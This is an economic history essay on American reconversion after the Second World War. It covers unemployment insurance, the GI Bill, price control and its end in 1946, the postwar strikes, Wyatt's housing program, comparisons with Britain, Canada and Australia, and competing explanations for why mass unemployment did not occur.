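War industries released more than 2.5 million workers in the month after Japan surrendered. These workers relied on unemployment insurance, which each state ran under its own law and which did not cover seamen or government employees. State funds had built up large reserves during the war, when few people needed to claim. But state laws limited the weekly payment and the number of weeks, so in a slump people could have run out of benefits while much of the money stayed in the funds.

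Roosevelt repeatedly asked Congress to review the system, and *Postlude to War* records that Congress defeated every proposal to widen it. Opponents argued that the states could judge what their unemployed needed and run their own programs. Wages and living costs differed between states, so a single national payment could have been too high in some and too low in others. But the federal government had decided where to build war plants and when to close them, and many workers had moved to another state for a job. Unemployment was low, so nobody found out how the state systems would have coped with the eight million unemployed that Washington expected.

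A shipyard welder who joined the Army in 1943 and came home in late 1945 could draw up to $1,040 in allowances over a year, or train for another trade at public expense, if the yard no longer needed him. A welder who stayed at the same yard until it laid him off could claim only his state's unemployment benefits. If the yard belonged to the Navy, he was a government employee and had no unemployment insurance. A civilian could also lose his job because a returning veteran reclaimed it.

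Both men could go to the US Employment Service, which matched workers with vacancies. The federal government had taken over the state employment offices during the war, and Congress wanted to give them back. Roosevelt and Truman feared that this would break up a national network just when people most needed to hear about jobs in other states. Canadian planners had the same worry about rival provincial services. Congress refused Truman's request to keep federal control during reconversion and put the return of the offices into a bill cutting wartime spending. Truman let the bill lapse without signing it, so the offices stayed under federal control for the time being.

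The dispute continued into 1947, when Congress rejected another presidential proposal for the service, as the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Bulletin* (1947) reported. But national control did not guarantee equal treatment. In 1946, while the offices were still federal, 24 percent of the job orders they processed explicitly discriminated by race, according to Althoff and Szerman.

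### Canada and Australia

Canada set up a similar range of benefits, which became known as the Veterans Charter. Veterans without work could draw an allowance for as long as they had served, up to 52 weeks. Those in vocational training received $60 a month if single and $80 if married, with more for children, according to *Post War Planning*, a collection of wartime Canadian material. A veteran who had served two years could get funding for three university years. A separate law helped veterans buy a farm, or a small rural home if they had another source of income.

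Canadian officials had more say over training than American ones. A Canadian veteran first saw a welfare officer, and a district board then decided whether to approve the course and the grant. American veterans could take their money to any approved school that would admit them. The Canadian procedure probably made it harder for worthless schools to recruit students, but it also gave officials the kind of discretion that hurt Black veterans in the American South.

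Bound and Turner cite a Canadian study by the economists Thomas Lemieux and David Card, who estimated that service and the benefits added 0.27 to 0.46 years of education after high school. Canada is a good place to measure this because relatively few French speakers served, which makes Quebec a useful comparison group, and because far fewer Canadians than Americans served in the Korean War. The similar result supports the view that the American gains were real but moderate.

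Australia's Commonwealth Reconstruction Training Scheme also paid for veterans' university and technical courses. It accompanied a government promise of full employment for civilians, whereas the GI Bill passed without any such commitment.

### Political standing and the debt to veterans

American help seems to have gone to the people with the most political support rather than to those who stood to lose the most. The American Legion and four-fifths of the Senate supported veterans. Congress refused to improve unemployment insurance, a change that would have challenged the states' control over their programs. Cost does not explain the refusal, because the state funds already held large reserves.

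The GI Bill also did not adjust benefits for what each veteran had lost. A veteran who spent ten months at a desk in Kansas qualified for the same year of allowances as one who spent ten months in combat. Young men whose parents could have paid for college were equally eligible for the education money, and Stanley's results suggest that they gained the most from it.

Supporters answered that the government owed veterans something it did not owe civilians. About 61 percent of those who served had been drafted, and they spent years on military pay while civilians earned overtime in war plants. Roosevelt said at the signing that veterans had made a "greater economic sacrifice" than everyone else. Collins and Zimran found that older veterans ended up no better off than similar nonveterans and that fewer of them ran their own businesses. This fits the supporters' argument, since it suggests that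 the benefits did little more than make up for lost years of work.

A presidential commission under General Omar Bradley, who had run the VA after the war, reviewed veterans' benefits in 1956. The Social Security Administration's *President's Commission on Veterans' Pensions* summarizes the findings. Veterans had more education, better jobs and higher incomes than nonveterans of the same age, and only 9 percent thought their service had been a handicap in later life. These findings do not prove that veterans lost nothing by serving, because the forces had selected healthier and better-educated men, and many had since used the GI Bill. The commission concluded that service was an obligation of citizenship and did not by itself justify special privileges, and that benefits should make up for significant sacrifices that resulted from it.

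A debt to veterans is a good reason to give them more than civilians, but it does not justify leaving government arsenal workers without unemployment insurance. The Senate committee also defended the GI Bill as "enlightened self interest", warning of "disaster and chaos" if veterans could not return to civilian life. Millions of unemployed munitions workers would have posed much the same danger.

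The gap between the two groups later narrowed. By 1958 civilian federal employees had unemployment insurance, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Insurance for Ex-Servicemen* (1958) recommended a permanent program for former servicemen on the same model. The federal government would pay for the benefits, and state law would set the terms.

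## Inflation, housing and strikes

Most people who needed unemployment benefits in 1946 soon found work. They had more trouble finding a place to live, and a week's factory pay bought less than it had during the war. The country had inflation, strikes and a housing shortage instead of mass unemployment. Officials had warned of all three by September 1945, and the government had a wartime office or order for dealing with each, but gave it up before the problem had passed.

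### How price control worked

Wartime incomes rose much faster than the supply of goods. Without controls, shoppers would have bid prices up until the extra money bought no more than before. The Office of Price Administration (OPA) prevented this by setting maximum prices and rationing the scarcest goods, so households saved what they could not spend. According to Time, they had about $130 billion in bonds and savings accounts at the end of 1945. Price control had only postponed this spending, so the ceilings would have to last until factories caught up with demand.

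The price ceilings also relied on other controls. Remington, in *The Veterans Emergency Housing Program*, gives the example of nails. In early 1946, manufacturers could earn more at the legal prices by making wire into fencing than into nails, so builders ran short of nails. During the war, officials could have ordered manufacturers to make them. With most production controls gone, the Office of Price Administration (OPA) had to raise the price of nails instead. OPA's *Seventeenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended March 31, 1946* (1946) noted that such increases could have been avoided if direct controls had continued.

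Officials disagreed about how fast to lift wartime controls. In January 1945 Roosevelt warned that people and businesses had enough money for "a buying spree", and wanted to keep price control and allocation while goods were scarce. OPA wanted production controls to continue because its work depended on them, but Julius Krug at the War Production Board wanted to drop them quickly. Truman eventually had a successor agency keep about 60 orders, in fields such as textiles and construction. The public was impatient for controls to end, which helped Krug's case. OPA stopped rationing gasoline, fuel oil and processed foods the day after the news of Japan's surrender, and by the end of the year it rationed only sugar, according to *Postlude to War*.

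The price ceilings held through the first winter. Consumer prices rose by less than 1 percent in the first quarter of 1946, and that was nearly all of the increase since August 1945.

### Wages after the overtime stopped

Roosevelt had also asked for a system for settling labor disputes after the war, but nobody set one up. During the war, unions had promised not to strike, and the National War Labor Board had settled disputes and limited wage increases. The promise expired on V-J Day. Unions wanted to bargain freely again and employers largely agreed, so the board had planned only to finish its cases and close. When Truman asked the board to carry on, its members replied that it was already too weak, and it dissolved at the end of 1945.

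The main dispute was over lost overtime. Someone who worked 48 hours a week got time and a half for the last eight, so weekly pay equaled 52 hours at the basic rate (40 + 8 × 1.5). When the week went back to 40 hours, pay fell by 23 percent. Making up the difference would have taken a 30 percent increase in the hourly rate (52 ÷ 40 = 1.3), which the auto workers' union asked General Motors for.

Truman's order of August 18, 1945 let employers raise wages without approval as long as they did not use the increase to seek higher price ceilings. The administration thought profits were high enough to pay for sizable raises, but many companies refused to grant them unless OPA let them charge more. In November, Truman called a national labor-management conference to find a way of settling such disputes, but the participants did not agree on one. Truman then appointed fact-finding boards, which had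 prestige but no power to impose a settlement.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the result in days idle, the number of workers on strike multiplied by the working days they missed:

| Period | Days idle (million) |
|---|---|
| The whole war, December 1941 to V-J Day | 36.3 |
| September to December 1945 | 27.6 |
| January 1946 | 19.7 |
| February 1946 | 22.9 |
| March to May 1946 | 41.8 |
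| June to December 1946 | 31.7 |

Roughly 5,000 strikes began in 1946, about as many as in 1944, but the average strike lasted 24 days, up from less than six in 1944. About 750,000 steelworkers struck for 25 days, and more than 400,000 coal miners struck for 59.

The steel strike ended the attempt to raise wages without raising prices. In February 1946 the government let the steel companies charge more, and the union accepted a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. The Office of Price Administration then began to allow higher price ceilings to cover raises that matched those already agreed in other industries.

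Workers' real earnings still fell. Average weekly earnings in manufacturing dropped from $47.50 in January 1945 to $43.35 in June 1946, according to the Office of Price Administration's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946* (1946). Consumer prices rose 4.9 percent over the same months, so a week's pay bought 13 percent less. Hourly rates had gone up, but weekly earnings fell because people worked shorter hours and moved out of well-paid war plants.

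OPA argued that these raises explained little of the rise in prices. In 15 large industries, hourly earnings had risen 11.4 percent since their wartime peak. Labor made up about 16 percent of the value of what these industries produced, so a price increase of 1.8 percent (0.114 × 0.161) would have covered the raises. Prices had risen 6.4 percent. The calculation left out higher material prices and any loss of efficiency, so it understates the price increase companies needed. Still, after-tax profits were at a record high in the spring of 1946, which suggests that many companies could have paid higher wages without raising prices. Carmakers and other companies that were still retooling were less able to do so.

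### The end of price control

OPA's legal authority expired on June 30, 1946. Truman had asked Congress for an early extension in September 1945 and repeated the request four times. The long delay was itself harmful, because sellers who expected price ceilings to rise or end soon had a reason to hold goods back.

The bill that Congress passed on June 28 preserved OPA but included an amendment by Senator Robert Taft that guaranteed manufacturers their 1941 profit margins on top of current costs. In a veto message published by the Truman Library (1946), Truman estimated that the amendment would add $225 to $250 to the price of a cheap car and about 20 percent to the price of building materials other than lumber. He said the choice was between "inflation with a statute and inflation without one". His veto left the country without price or rent control for 25 days.

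On the first day, prime beef at the Chicago stockyards sold for $22 a hundred pounds, compared with the old ceiling of $18, according to Time. Truman's message of July 25, also from the Truman Library (1946), reported that basic commodities had risen more in 26 days than in the previous three years:

| Period | Basic commodities | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| May 1943 to March 1946 (34 months) | +7.7% | +4.1% |
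| March to June 1946 (3 months) | +4.4% | +2.4% |
| The lapse (for consumer prices, June to July) | +24.8% | +5.9% |

The official figures somewhat overstate the rise in what people paid, because many families had already been buying meat on the black market. Time's *Leveling Off?* reported that retail meat prices in Manhattan and other big cities soon began to settle below June's black-market level, though well above the former price ceilings.

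The law that Truman signed on July 25 restored price control in a weaker form. It used profit margins from 1940, which were lower than those of 1941, but still required some price increases that would not raise output. It also divided responsibility between OPA and the secretary of agriculture, and created an independent board that could remove or restore price ceilings. When the board restored ceilings on meat, farmers kept cattle off the market and butchers ran out. Truman ended meat controls in October, shortly before the Republicans won both houses of Congress. On November 9 he ended almost all the remaining controls, but kept those on rents, sugar and rice.

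Remington thought that Truman had no real choice by then. Sellers were holding goods back, some deliberately to force an end to price control, and the industries under ceilings no longer gave the controls even passive support. The problem was that OPA's ceilings worked only while sellers expected them to last, which depended on Congress. OPA itself was prepared, with years of experience and work on postwar pricing that had started in 1943.

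Average consumer prices rose about 8 percent from 1945 to 1946 and another 14 percent in 1947. According to Truman's message (Truman Library, 1947), food prices had risen 29 percent between the end of price control and June 30, 1947, but the cost of living had leveled off that spring.

### Wilson Wyatt's housing program

Builders started only 225,000 nonfarm homes in 1945, compared with 937,000 in the peak year of 1925. In September 1945 Truman warned Congress that the housing shortage would get worse as veterans came home. Within weeks the War Production Board gave in to pressure and dropped the order that limited nonessential construction. Builders turned to shops, hotels and factories, whose owners had money and wanted to spend their profits before the government taxed them. By June 1946 about a quarter of married veterans were living in someone else's household, according to *Veterans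 Housing Plans and Present Accommodations as of June 1946*.

In December 1945 Truman appointed Wilson Wyatt, a former mayor of Louisville, as housing expediter. Wyatt set a target of 1.2 million homes started in 1946 and 1.5 million in 1947. Congress would not pay for low-rent public housing, so the program had to work mainly through private builders. It had several tools:

- From March 26, 1946, most other new buildings needed federal approval.
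- Builders of homes priced at up to $10,000, or renting for up to $80 a month, got first claim on scarce materials, and dealers had to set stock aside for them.
- Price and wage controls held down building costs.
- Producers of some materials received a premium for output above a quota.
- Manufacturers of prefabricated houses could get federal loans and a guaranteed market.

The premiums could work when officials had correctly identified what was holding up production. Foundries that made cast-iron drainpipe, for example, could not afford to run a sixth day each week. A premium covered the extra cost, officials secured more pig iron for the foundries, and monthly output rose from about 28,000 tons to 47,000 by October. Output of the main building materials was 89 percent higher in August than in December.

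Houses came more slowly. Remington's estimates for the first ten months of 1946 show how much of the total was temporary or unfinished:

| Type of home | Started | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 550,000 | 310,000 |
| Conversions of existing buildings | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Military buildings reused as temporary homes | 190,000 | 70,000 |
| Prefabricated | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Trailers and local emergency housing | 65,000 | 40,000 |
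| Total | 885,000 | 500,000 |

Over the full year, builders started about a million homes, 670,500 of them permanent, and completed some 700,000. A house that normally took three or four months to build was taking almost seven. Wyatt announced the target in February, but Congress did not pass the act funding the premiums until May. Strikes in steel and coal reduced the year's output of steel and pig iron by about 15 percent. Commercial projects begun before March also used up materials, and for the first two months officials approved another $145 million of nonresidential building a week.

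The program probably still added many homes. Wood's February 1946 Federal Reserve memorandum, *The Veterans' Emergency Housing Program*, reported earlier estimates of 450,000 to 500,000 new units for the year. Builders started at least 170,000 more permanent homes than those estimates predicted, but other forecasts from that winter were also too low, so the program may not account for the whole difference.

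Wyatt's program failed after price controls ended. Materials became more expensive, builders hesitated to start houses that might soon lose value, and veterans balked at the prices. Many veterans wanted to rent, but only 20 to 25 percent of the new permanent homes were for rent. Wyatt resigned in early December. Ten days later Truman announced the end of builders' priority ratings, in a statement published by the Truman Library (1946), and in June 1947 Congress repealed most of the remaining powers.

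Home building grew anyway. Truman told Congress that the country had gained about 835,000 new houses and apartments in 1947 (Truman Library, 1948), which shows that a high level of building no longer required Wyatt's controls. It does not prove that the controls had been useless, because builders had begun some of these homes under the program, and the materials industry it had helped to expand supplied many of the rest. Remington mainly criticized how quickly the wartime limits were relaxed in the autumn of 1945, arguing that a slower relaxation would have made such drastic controls unnecessary in 1946.

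### Britain keeps its controls

Britain's Labour government kept rationing, price control, food subsidies and the allocation of materials. In July 1946 it began to ration bread, which the wartime government had never done. Bread rationing lasted two years, and meat rationing lasted until 1954. British retail prices rose by about 3 percent in 1946 and 7 percent in 1947, roughly half the American rates or less. Britain also kept a wartime order that sent labor disputes to arbitration. It lost about 2 million working days to strikes in 1946, compared with 116 million in the United States, which had two to three times as many workers.

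These controls could only share out the coal that was available. British mines had fewer workers than before the war and produced about a sixth less coal in 1946 than in 1938, while power stations needed much more. Economic advisers warned the government during 1946 that stocks would not last the winter. Emanuel Shinwell, the minister of fuel and power, played down the danger and hoped output would rise once the state took over the mines in January 1947. Ministers were also reluctant to cut deliveries to factories making goods for export, so for months they promised industry more coal than it could get.

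Heavy snow and frost at the end of January then stopped coal trains and ships. On February 7, 1947, Shinwell announced that industry in London, the southeast, the Midlands and the northwest would lose its electricity, and that households there would go without for five hours a day. More than 2 million people were soon out of work, most of them for a few weeks. Britain had avoided mass unemployment during demobilization, but the fuel shortage briefly caused it eighteen months later.

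### Whether control ended too early

Truman and the Office of Price Administration (OPA) argued that one more year of firm control would have let supply catch up with demand. Output of civilian goods was already above its 1941 level in June 1946, and prices had been fairly stable until that spring. Truman and OPA feared another boom and slump like the one after the First World War, when consumer prices peaked at 108 percent above their prewar level, according to OPA's *Sixteenth Quarterly Report*.

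Their opponents replied that the price ceilings were prolonging the shortages. They argued that if producers could charge more, they would make more, and prices would come down again. The rise in nail output supports this argument. It nearly tripled between January and October 1946, after officials had raised the price and helped producers in other ways. Britain's experience also shows that a government can share out a scarce good for years without ending the shortage.

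But this argument explains particular shortages better than the general one. American civilian production set records in the first and second quarters of 1946, while the price ceilings were in force, so the ceilings are unlikely to have held back output as a whole. Households also had far more money than there were goods to buy, and would have bought everything in the shops at the old prices whatever manufacturers did.

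The warnings of disaster were wrong too. Consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1939 and early 1948, much less than during the First World War and its aftermath. No slump like that of 1920 and 1921 followed, and the recession that began in late 1948 was mild. Ending price control in 1946 instead of 1947 therefore probably hurt families on fixed incomes and people whose savings lost value more than it hurt the economy as a whole.

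Some of the worst shortages, such as the meat shortage of 1946, came when price ceilings were in force but sellers expected them to be lifted. A farmer who thinks cattle prices will be decontrolled in a month has a strong reason to wait to sell. Either a firm extension in the autumn of 1945 or a fixed date for ending control would have weakened that incentive, but Congress left the matter open until the last week of June 1946.

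## Why mass unemployment did not come, and how much planning contributed

Most of the families who were short of houses and meat in 1946 had work, which is surprising given how far output had fallen. Under Okun's law, a rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about one percentage point for every 2 percent fall in real GDP. Fujita and colleagues estimate that real GDP fell 24 percent at the end of the war, which implies a 12-point rise in unemployment. The actual rise was about 3 points, from 1 percent in the first half of 1945 to 4.2 percent in the spring of 1946.

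### Where the missing unemployment went

A country's output depends on how many people are in the labor force, what share of them have jobs, how many hours they work and how much they produce in an hour. Okun's law works when these fall together in their usual proportions, but in 1945 they did not. The table is a rough calculation from the figures that Fujita and colleagues report, with output per hour as whatever is left over:

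| Component | Change, early 1945 to 1946 |
|---|---|
| Labor force, including the armed forces | −10% |
| Share of the labor force with a job | −3% |
| Average weekly hours (47 to 44) | −6% |
| Output per hour | −7% |
| Real GDP | −24% |

Their own statistical breakdown, which covers most of the 1940s, attributes the rule's failure about equally to the labor force, hours and productivity. Shorter hours helped because employers needed 107 people to do the work that 100 had done before.

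Headcounts show a similar pattern. According to Henderson, the armed forces shrank by 9.3 million between August 1945 and July 1946. Civilian employment grew by 4.2 million and unemployment by 1.5 million, so the labor force, including the armed forces, shrank by 3.6 million.

Among men, veterans account for this decline. Only 75 percent of them were working or looking for work in January 1946, and almost 20 percent said they were taking a vacation first. Others went to school. The share of men aged 20 to 24 who were enrolled rose from 8 percent in April 1940 to 22 percent in October 1946. About 14 percent of veterans in the labor force were unemployed in early 1946, close to the rate that forecasters in Washington had predicted for all workers, but this fell to 6 or 7 percent by the end of the year.

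### Work histories from six cities

Fujita and colleagues found survey records that show what happened to individual workers after their plants closed, which monthly totals cannot do. In early 1951 Gladys Palmer, of the University of Pennsylvania, and the Census Bureau collected detailed work histories from 13,555 people aged 25 and over in Philadelphia, New Haven, St. Paul, Chicago, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The economist Claudia Goldin later rediscovered some of the records and had them archived. She and others used the summaries on the front of the record cards. On the back, Fujita and colleagues found every job and every spell without one, with dates, employers and reasons for leaving. They could reconstruct these histories month by month for 7,207 people, most of them in Los Angeles, New Haven and Philadelphia.

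Most people who left a job in 1945 or 1946 went straight to another employer:

| How the job ended | New employer | Unemployed | Out of the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 71.9% | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Layoff | 70.7% | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| Military discharge | 63.5% | 9.1% | 27.5% |

These percentages probably make the transition look smoother than it was. Palmer interviewed only people who had worked for at least a month in 1950, which left out anyone who lost a war job and never worked again. They were also recalling events up to eleven years old, and someone who spent three weeks looking for work in 1945 could easily have forgotten it. But the same flaws affect the answers about 1947 and 1948, when the same share of laid-off workers, 70.7 percent, went straight to a new employer. Workers laid off during reconversion therefore seem to have been no less likely to do so than those laid off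 in the boom that followed.

Finding a job usually meant changing industry. Among 290 people who lost their jobs around the end of the war, 64 percent had been making durable goods, which include aircraft and ships. A year after the layoff, 86 percent were employed, about four in five of them in a different industry. The share working in shops and wholesale trade had risen from 7 to 25 percent.

The new jobs were often in lower-paying occupations. The cards do not record pay, so Fujita and colleagues ranked each occupation by its median income in 1950. They compared 306 people who lost civilian jobs in 1945 with 3,907 who kept theirs. The laid-off workers' average rank dropped sharply, partly because anyone without a job scored zero, and was still below its starting point four years later. Veterans did better, with the average rank of 1,344 veterans passing its prewar level within eight months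 of discharge and continuing to rise. Much of this later rise was due to their youth, since it largely disappeared for men over 30. The study also had no comparison group for veterans, so it cannot show how far they would have advanced without the war.

For civilians, the step down was smaller than economists usually find after job loss, and their rank had been rising just before the layoff. Fujita and colleagues conclude that the war had lifted these workers temporarily. A Labor Department survey they cite supports this for men. In the spring of 1945, men in aircraft, ordnance and shipbuilding plants earned 80 percent more than in 1941, while men in other factories earned 36 percent more. By the next winter, the war workers had lost this extra gain, and their pay was 25 percent above its 1941 level, compared with 26 percent for the other men.

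### Why employers were hiring

People could move this quickly only because there were vacancies, and somebody had to be buying what the new workers made. Commerce Department figures from Econlib (2010), in the prices of each year, show what replaced the government's purchases:

| $ billion | 1945 | 1947 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | 93.0 | 36.3 | −56.7 |
| Consumption | 120.0 | 162.0 | +42.0 |
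| Private investment | 10.8 | 35.0 | +24.2 |
| Net exports | −0.8 | 10.8 | +11.6 |
| GDP | 223.0 | 244.1 | +21.1 |

Consumption grew most in dollars, but consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over these two years, so it grew only about 10 percent in real terms. Investment more than tripled.

Fujita and colleagues built a model of the economy to explain this surge. In the model, consumption, private investment and government purchases together cannot exceed what the economy produces each quarter. Investment includes houses, cars and refrigerators as well as factories and machines. When the government takes a large share of output for the war, people cut investment more than everyday consumption, because a family can keep an old car for three more years but cannot put off eating.

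In the model, 1.5 percent of the country's stock of houses, cars and machines wears out each quarter, while growth in population and technology raises the stock that people want by about 1.2 percent. If wartime investment only replaced what wore out, the stock would fall about 5 percent further behind each year and be 14 percent too small after three years. Once the government stops buying tanks, factories can make other things, and investment jumps and stays high until the gap closes. This would happen even if households had no war bonds and the government had never rationed anything.

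The model reproduces the wartime slump in investment and the boom afterwards, although it predicts a larger rise in consumption than occurred. It also depends on the strong assumption that people knew the whole course of war spending from the spring of 1940. To match the speed of the real boom, Fujita and colleagues also had to assume that investment responds to incentives far more strongly than economists usually think. The model can explain why there was so much work in 1946, but it leaves out job search and therefore has no unemployment. The evidence that people found work quickly comes from Palmer's cards.

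### Did wartime savings pay for the boom?

The older explanation, which the Council of Economic Advisers gave in December 1946, combines pent-up demand with households' wartime savings. The economic historian Robert Higgs objects that households never drew down these savings. In Moser's figures, total savings grew from $151.1 billion in November 1945 to $168.5 billion at the end of 1947.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when one family spends its bank balance on a refrigerator, the money moves to somebody else's account, so total deposits need not fall. People did save less of their current income, with the saving rate falling from 25.5 percent in 1944 to 9.5 percent in 1946 and 4.3 percent in 1947. Families with war bonds may have felt able to stop saving, as Sapir suspected, but we cannot tell from the totals whether they did. Spending returned to roughly its prewar share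 of disposable income without going above it, which fits Klein's view that people were going back to prewar habits.

Moser also argues that pent-up demand came too late to prevent mass unemployment. Consumer spending in 1946 offset at most 20 percent of the fall in government spending, and the economists Richard Vedder and Lowell Gallaway point out that unemployment was already low before pent-up demand could have had much effect. This is a good argument against crediting car sales, since factories could not yet supply many cars. But Sapir's figures showed extra spending on food and clothing by early 1946, and manufacturers who expected customers kept workers on while they retooled.

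Cheap credit may have helped too. Treasury bills paid between 0.38 and 1.14 percent from the end of the war through 1948, while inflation averaged 8.5 percent, so borrowers could repay in dollars that were worth much less. Fujita and colleagues leave this out of their model and recommend studying it further.

Foreign buyers were another source of demand. *Net Exports and the Avoidance of High Unemployment During Reconversion, 1945–1947* (2011) traces the export surplus back through the industries that supplied it and credits it with 1.33 million jobs in 1946 and 1.97 million in 1947, close to half of the growth in private employment. These figures count the workers who made the exports, but those workers might have had jobs anyway, since American customers were waiting for many of the same goods.

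### Confidence, wages and doubtful output figures

Higgs's own explanation is that investors regained confidence in the government. He argues that business owners put off long-term investments in the late 1930s because they feared the New Deal would eventually take their property or its profits. During the war, more than ten thousand executives went to work in federal agencies. As president, Truman distrusted many of Roosevelt's advisers, and Congress removed the job guarantee from the employment bill. Private investment rose from $7.4 billion in 1943 to $33.1 billion in 1946, and *Expectations of a Post-WWII Depression* reports that it averaged 16.5 percent of GDP from 1946 to 1951.

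But a shortage of houses and machines would also produce the rise in investment that Higgs attributes to confidence. The timing of the optimism doesn't settle the matter, because *Fortune*'s executives were already hopeful in May 1944, when Roosevelt was still president and had proposed an economic bill of rights only four months earlier. Britain is harder for Higgs to explain, because it elected a Labour government that took over the coal mines and kept rationing and price control, and unemployment still stayed low. Confidence may have made the American boom larger or longer, but Britain got through demobilization without a similar political change.

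Henderson gives most of the credit to the return from central planning to markets. Ending the wartime bans on civilian production was necessary, because no company could hire people to build cars while the government banned car production. But the end of price controls cannot explain why peak unemployment was so low, because unemployment peaked in the spring of 1946 and the controls were not removed until that summer and autumn.

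*The great depression of 1946* (Vedder and Gallaway, 1991) offers a market explanation, arguing that unemployment stayed low after the war because labor became cheaper relative to what it produced. It measures this with the *adjusted real wage*, the hourly wage divided by prices and then by output per hour. If pay rises by 4 percent after inflation and output per hour also rises by 4 percent, labor is no more expensive relative to what it produces. *An Industry-Level Panel Analysis of Vedder and Gallaway's Adjusted Real Wage Model* (Taylor and Xue, 2024) reports that in Vedder and Gallaway's data for 1900 to 1989, a 1 percent rise in this measure went with a rise in unemployment of about a third of a percentage point.

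The economist Bradford De Long objected that high unemployment could cause high real wages, rather than the reverse. Vedder and Gallaway answered with statistical tests on data from 1959 to 1996, and Taylor and Xue found support for the theory in industry data from 1920 to 1938. Neither dataset covers 1946. The price-control agency's figures for 15 large industries fit the theory badly, since hourly earnings there rose faster than product prices. Unless output per hour also rose, labor in those industries was becoming more expensive. The economy as a whole may have differed, but checking that requires a reliable measure of wartime output.

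Higgs doubts that the absence of mass unemployment is a puzzle. During the war, government agencies set the prices the government paid, so the value of a bomber in GDP is partly arbitrary. Private output, which excludes government purchases, rose by 29.5 percent in 1946 even as official GDP fell. If the wartime figures were inflated, output fell by less than the official figures show, and the absence of mass unemployment needs less explanation.

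This is a good reason not to treat 1946 as a depression for consumers, but it explains only part of the decline in output, because people also worked less. In the rough breakdown above, total hours fell by about 18 percent. That fall does not depend on how military goods were priced, so Higgs's doubts could explain only the 7 percent fall in output per hour.

### Were women pushed out of the count?

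The writer Frances Coppola argues that the low postwar unemployment rate was "a massive statistical fudge" because it left out millions of women who gave up looking for work after employers turned them away.

Many employers did turn women away. US Employment Service records analyzed in *The Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation* (Rose 2018) show that women got 37.7 percent of the jobs the service filled in mid-1944 and 28.4 percent at the end of 1945. The decline was steepest in manufacturing and government, where women competed with veterans. In October 1945, women were between 60 and 77 percent of the people claiming unemployment benefits in Atlanta, Trenton and Columbus, although they had made up about 35 percent of the civilian labor force at their wartime peak. Between 60 and 81 percent of the vacancies at employment offices in those cities were for men only, and the jobs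 open to women would have paid them about half what they had earned before.

Fujita and colleagues think more women left work for family reasons than because employers pushed them out. In a 1951 census survey, about 20 million women said they had worked at some point during the war, and 4.2 million of them had not worked after it. Half of this group gave family responsibilities as the reason, and only 4 percent said they had been laid off or couldn't find suitable work. But they were answering about six years later, and a woman who lost her job and then had a baby might give the baby as her reason. Another 18 percent said their families did not want them to work, so leaving was not necessarily their free choice.

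Fujita and colleagues also point out that women's unemployment rate was lower than men's in 1946. That cannot settle the question, because the rate excludes women who had stopped looking for work. The pattern by age is more persuasive. By March 1946, women aged 20 to 44, the most likely to have young children, had returned to their 1940 rates of participation, while teenagers and women aged 45 to 64 had kept about half of their wartime gains.

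Better evidence comes from women who stated their plans before the layoffs. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, published a reply to Coppola that uses a Labor Department survey from the spring of 1945. Of the women in war industries, 25 percent planned to stop working after the war, and by winter 29 percent had left the labor force. In other industries, 5 percent planned to leave and 5 percent did. The reply applies these percentages to all working women, which gives nearly 2 million planned departures. Women's employment outside farming fell by 2.2 million between August 1945 and February 1946, and about half a million of those women were officially counted as unemployed. The other 1.7 million left the labor force, fewer than had planned to.

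The calculation overcounts war workers by including all 4.6 million women in semi-skilled factory jobs. Fujita and colleagues cite a figure of only 16 percent for the share of working women in war industries. At that share, the expected number of departures falls to about 1.6 million, which is still close to 1.7 million. Some women may have planned to leave because they expected discrimination, so these figures do not prove that every departure was voluntary.

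In the first quarter of 1946, 2.7 million people were unemployed in a civilian labor force of 54 million, a rate of about 5 percent. The count could have missed some unemployment. But even on the extreme assumption that all 1.7 million women wanted a job and looked for one, the rate would have been about 8 percent, which is serious but roughly half of what Washington had forecast.

Much of the harm to women was easy to see. Only 34 percent of the women who had worked in aircraft, ordnance and shipbuilding plants in the spring of 1945 had a job that winter, compared with 74 percent of the men. Another 29 percent of the women had left the labor force, and more than a third were still looking for work. In its reply, the Cato Institute concedes that discrimination was widespread but argues that it mainly hurt women who had worked before the war and could not afford to stop, because they had to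 accept worse jobs.

### What planning could have caused

The main causes of the boom had little to do with plans for the transition. The war itself caused the shortage of houses and machines. Foreigners would have needed American goods even without a reconversion office in Washington, and most women who left work probably did so for family reasons. Planners could, however, affect how fast factories reopened, how much money people had between jobs and how many of them went to school.

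Fast contract settlement is the planning measure most likely to have helped. According to a 1947 study that Fujita and colleagues cite, about half of the industries that had to convert expected to reach break-even output within a month. When the physical work takes a month, a year's wait for payment or for the Army to remove its machines could easily become the main delay. But the experience of 1919 is a reason not to give settlement too much credit, because factory employment recovered within a year even though the government left many claims unpaid.

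The GI Bill's school places came too late to explain why unemployment peaked so low. Moser estimates that the 800,000 veterans in college in September 1946 would have added 1.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate if none of them could find work. But veterans' enrollment surged in the late summer and autumn, several months after unemployment peaked. Even without the benefits, some of these veterans would have gone to college and others would have found jobs.

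Readjustment allowances supported spending, but they also gave veterans a reason to register as unemployed and take longer to find a job. About half of the 1.8 million people unemployed at one point were veterans. Discharge pay probably helped others to rest before looking for work. In January 1946, almost 20 percent of the 8.6 million veterans, or about 1.7 million people, were on vacation. If all of them had been looking for work without success, the unemployment rate would again have been about 8 percent. Adding the 1.7 million women would raise it to about 11 percent, still below the forecast of 15 percent.

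Discharge pay could have lowered the unemployment rate by 3 percentage points at most. The actual effect must have been smaller, because many of the men who received it could have lived on savings or family support without it, and others would have found jobs quickly. The effect was also partly luck, since the government's forecasters had overlooked the time veterans would take off before looking for work.

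The public employment offices contributed less than planners had hoped. By Rose's figures, the number of jobs they filled each month fell by 65 percent during 1945, as soldiers were coming home. In December, 644,448 veterans applied to the offices for work, and 116,793 got jobs through them. Most people who moved straight from one employer to another must have found the new job without the offices' help.

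Comparing countries does not isolate the effect of planning either. Britain, Canada and Australia all had low unemployment under quite different arrangements, which suggests that the shortage of goods mattered more than any particular plan. But all three governments had prepared, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without preparation.

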